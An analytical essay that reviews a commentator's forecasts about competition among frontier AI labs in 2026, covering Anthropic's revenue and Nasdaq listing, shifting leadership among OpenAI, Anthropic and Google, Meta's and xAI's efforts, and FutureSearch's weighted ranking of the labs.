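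Anthropic got there sooner. Evans reported that its annualized revenue had passed $47 billion in May, up from $30 billion in April and $9 billion at the end of 2025. OpenAI's had apparently just passed $30 billion. The two figures are not quite comparable because Anthropic counts revenue before paying the partners that run its models, while OpenAI counts it afterwards. OpenAI would still be ahead only if those payments took more than 36 percent of Anthropic's revenue.

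An annual rate of this kind is 28 days of revenue multiplied by 13, so a few unusually good weeks can inflate it. Revenue for the whole second quarter is a steadier measure. According to 深流研究所, which cites Bloomberg, Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion that quarter, equivalent to $46 billion a year, and made its first operating profit. By the end of July its annual rate had passed $65 billion. Growth since May was closer to five times a year than ten, so Epoch AI was right to warn that growth rates tend to fall as companies get larger.

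Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. 字母榜 reports that it raised $81.34 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, while 虎嗅网 reports $93.5 billion. The two figures probably describe the same sale before and after the banks used their option to sell extra shares after the listing, because the larger figure is almost exactly 15 percent higher, the usual size of that option.

At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, or 23 times its July revenue rate. Private investors had valued it at $965 billion, about 21 times its May rate, so most of the increase came from higher revenue.

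The revenue is strong evidence for the first half of Li's thesis, that coding is a valuable product, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic can keep its customers. *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026) called November 2025 a turning point for coding models and counted five changes of the "best" model among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Developers' move to Codex in the spring also showed how readily they switch. Anthropic's revenue kept growing because the market was expanding fast enough to replace the customers Anthropic lost. A better test of its advantage will come when the market's growth slows and Anthropic has to win customers from OpenAI to grow.

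## Which labs did he expect to lead, and where did that leave xAI and Meta?

In December 2025 Li put GPT, Claude and Gemini at the top, with xAI and Meta behind. He said in the eighth review that the leaders were taking turns in the lead (交替领先). By April 2026 he was calling OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the big three.

xAI had lost ground in his account. In the fifth review Li counted it among the labs trying to become the next Google, but by the eighth he was mentioning it in the same breath as Meta. StationLM's software garbled most of that passage, so it's clearer where he placed xAI than why.

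### How the lead changed hands

Li's favourite had changed more than once by then. He had thought very highly of a company that the software wrote as "AZR", probably Anthropic, before he favoured Google and then OpenAI.

The releases of late 2025 came in quick succession, starting with Google's Gemini 3. Claude Opus 4.5 then put Anthropic back in front on some tests of coding and agents, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved on difficult reasoning, according to S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026). Each model was best at something different, so "taking turns" is a slight simplification.

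By spring, attention had moved from Google to Anthropic, whose coding tool had spread widely. Stratechery's *Myth and Mythos* remarked that a new winner seemed to emerge every few months and that it was now Anthropic's turn. It added that Anthropic had been growing exponentially for some time, but its revenue had been too small for most people to notice. So some of these apparent changes of leader were shifts in attention. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April and closed much of the gap.

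No later model has led Epoch AI's capabilities index for as long as GPT-4 did. Customers adapted to the shorter leads. Several business leaders told Axios that their IT departments were avoiding long commitments to any one model so they could switch. An investor with stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic was more worried about a single lab becoming dominant than about picking the wrong one. Li's advice to own a basket of labs suits such a market.

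Google then fell behind. SemiAnalysis' *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* described a race between only OpenAI and Anthropic, and said Google had "faded dramatically" after Gemini 3 Pro, mainly because it had no convincing coding agent. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects also listed only Anthropic and OpenAI as the best closed labs (those that keep their models' weights private), but said Google could reasonably be expected to catch up. Google also lost several leading researchers, including its chief scientist. By December, Google again had one of the strongest public models, Gemini 4, so Li's group of three has held up better than the group of two.

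### What keeps the top group small

Li's explanation starts with data. He thought a lab could add data for a new ability more easily than Amazon had been able to add a new kind of product, and the leading labs were already doing this for slides, spreadsheets and finance. A lab with a good system for collecting data and training on it can reuse that system for each new ability, while a newcomer has to build one first.

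If adding data is easy, a rich company can do it too. Li's argument explains why the leaders can expand into new work, but it doesn't explain very well why Meta or SpaceX can't follow them.

Lambert's reasoning fills some of this gap. He argued that people who rely on coding agents will always pay for the best one, and said he would pay $2,000 a month himself. If most professionals feel the same way, a slightly better model earns much more than its nearest rival, and the lab can spend that money on the next model.

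OpenAI and Anthropic take in 89% of AI start-ups' revenue, according to the headline of The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*. That group excludes Google and Meta. Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Li had described a deal of about that size in December. Very few newcomers could raise as much before they had a product to sell.

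Sonali Basak, chief investment strategist at iCapital, however, said in Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) that a company does not need the best and most expensive model to succeed. She and Lambert may both be right, but about different customers. An engineer whose time is expensive has good reason to buy the best model, while a company sorting millions of routine emails may prefer one that is nearly as good and much cheaper.

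### Why another good model would not be enough for Meta

Li said Meta needed a hit at least as big as ChatGPT because of its spending. He expected the company to spend $120 billion a year, and at that rate its $50 billion in cash would last five months.

His own figures make this condition look too weak. OpenAI's revenue was about $13 billion in 2025, roughly a ninth of the $120 billion Meta planned to spend. Even the $80 billion in subscriptions that Li imagined for OpenAI in 2030 would cover only two-thirds of that. Accountants spread the cost of chips over several years, which lowers the annual charge at first. Over five years, $120 billion comes to $24 billion a year. But if Meta spends $120 billion every year, by the fifth year it will be recording five of those charges, or $120 billion again.

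Meta can pay for some of this from advertising, and Li's argument leaves out the possibility that better AI will make that advertising more profitable. Basak thought the important question was whether AI could "fuel the core businesses" that had paid for it. If it can, Meta may earn a return on its models without having a famous assistant.

Stratechery (2026) observed that in the spring investors loved Google's results and hated Meta's, even though Meta's core business had done better. Google was already earning money from its AI investments, possibly all of it from Anthropic. The reaction supports Li's worry about Meta's spending but weakens his remedy, because Google had pleased investors by selling computing power to another lab, and Meta could try the same.

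### Meta's Muse models

Meta reorganised its AI work after Llama 4 disappointed users in 2025. It invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. The group's first major model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. SemiAnalysis thought Meta had arguably lost ground to its rivals since Llama 3.

In August Meta released new models that performed well at a much lower price. One of them, Muse Glimmer, was small enough to run on a laptop, and Meta let anyone download it. A Meta employee told Axios that the company still felt behind the leading labs. Muse Wonder followed in October, and Willison thought it might be Meta's first model in the same class as Anthropic's Fable.

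Meta has therefore done better on price than on the test Li set for it. It might still build a hit on a cheap model, since it can offer an assistant to everyone who uses Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp. But cheap models earn less per task, so Meta would need an enormous amount of use to pay for its data centres this way.

### xAI becomes part of SpaceX

Musk dealt with xAI's need for money by merging it into SpaceX in February 2026. In June, a week after SpaceX went public, it moved ahead with buying Cursor for $60 billion in stock, as *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* reported. The deal gave xAI a popular coding product, which it had lacked.

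xAI's models were still well behind in the spring. Grok 4.3 Beta, from April, scored 148.9 on Epoch AI's index, against 149.7 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 153.2 for Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. The margins of error overlap, but xAI had far more chips than either Chinese company and hadn't produced a clearly better model. SemiAnalysis reported that SpaceX was selling $26 billion worth of computing a year to Anthropic and Google. The sales are good business, but they suggest that SpaceX may not have expected more chips to put its own models in the lead.

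By August, Grok 4.6 was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max and just behind Anthropic's Fable 5 Max on one measure, the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Musk predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models". John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, said he would not say that either SpaceX or Meta had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic.

Musk expected Grok 4.7 within three to four weeks, after more training on SpaceX's own data. But he was comparing it with models already released. Axios reported that the leading labs had more capable models in reserve, including some they considered too sensitive to release, so the public scores made xAI look closer to them than it was.

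Li's ranking of xAI was right for most of the year, but Grok 4.6 shows that a company outside the top group can get close quickly if it has enough chips. Staying close and persuading programmers to pay for the model are harder.

### New labs and the next method

Li was more hopeful about some much smaller companies. He thought OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines had all seen the next paradigm coming and were betting on it. If online learning works, a lab that understands it first could join the leaders without repeating everything they did with older methods.

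OpenAI's presence on that list is a problem for the other two because it can test the same ideas with more chips and already has hundreds of millions of users for a model to learn from. A new lab would need a discovery that its rivals could not copy for a year or two, which is unlikely because researchers move between labs so often.

Li also talked about labs with narrower aims. He seems to have described Periodic Labs, which works on new materials and is led by people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In robotics, he named Physical Intelligence, Sunday and Generalist as hoping to become the OpenAI of their field. He put robotics at roughly GPT-0.5 to GPT-1, a long way from GPT-4. These specialized labs may have a better chance than a new chatbot company, because the big three cannot get data about robots or laboratory experiments from ChatGPT's users or from programmers.

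### FutureSearch's forecast

The forecasting company FutureSearch used a more formal method in early 2026. Its *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranked five labs from 1 (best) to 5 on model quality, data, computing power, talent and how far they had automated their own research.

| Lab | Model | Data | Computing | Talent | Automation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
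| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

Google had the best average rank, but FutureSearch gave more weight to talent and automation and so predicted that Anthropic would lead at the end of 2026. It didn't specify how much more. If each of those two tests counts *w* times as much as each of the others, Anthropic's ranks add up to 11 + 2*w* and Google's to 4 + 6*w*. The lower total wins, so Anthropic leads if *w* is above 1.75. At *w* = 3, Google and OpenAI tie for second, which is also where FutureSearch tentatively put them.

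FutureSearch and Li agreed on the top three labs and the two behind them, but disagreed about data. Li told start-ups that distinctive data mattered most, while FutureSearch thought Anthropic had the best model and the least data of the five, and concluded that people overrate data. The two views may be compatible, since Google's enormous store of emails and videos may do little for a coding agent, whereas a much smaller collection of well-chosen programming tasks could help a lot. Comparing models trained with the same computing power on different data would resolve more of the disagreement than comparing whole companies.

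FutureSearch and Li were also forecasting different things. FutureSearch was interested in the quality of the AI, so it considered ChatGPT's audience only as a source of data, while Li cared about the audience because it could become a business.

The forecast was doing well by August, when Anthropic's Fable 5 Max narrowly led the Artificial Analysis index. FutureSearch was also right that a shortage of chips would not stop Anthropic, despite outages and usage limits in the spring. Anthropic could rent from Google and SpaceX, the two companies FutureSearch had ranked highest for computing power. A lead in chips is therefore less of a barrier than Li's account suggests, as long as the owners will rent them to competitors.

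### Zeng Ming's doubts about the leaders

Zeng Ming (曾鸣), a former chief strategy officer of Alibaba, took a much longer view on Zhang's podcast in September 2026. The episode's title on Pod Engine quotes the claim that OpenAI and Anthropic are probably not the big winners of the "native era" (原生时代), which seems to mean the period when companies build products around AI from the start. The title also describes the conversation as being about the history of industries and the companies that will disappear.

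Li argued for the leading labs by comparing chatbots and coding to books, which Amazon sold before it expanded into other products. The comparison works if a lab can turn its first product into many others. If models become a commodity that anyone can rent, the labs may end up more like Netscape, whose browser introduced millions of people to the web before other companies made fortunes from it.

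Anthropic's record-breaking share sale shows that investors disagreed with Zeng, but investors can misjudge a whole era. A better test is what happens when a lab starts selling the same product as one of its customers. Cursor built its business on other companies' models and became part of a company that makes its own. Its loss of independence supports Li's view, though the $60 billion price supports Zeng's because it shows how valuable a product can become before its maker has a leading model.

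Zeng could be right even if Li's ranking of the labs is correct, because the best models may not produce the largest businesses. Li's basket would then be poor protection, since owning several labs only reduces the risk of picking the wrong lab, and the better investment would have been the companies using their models.
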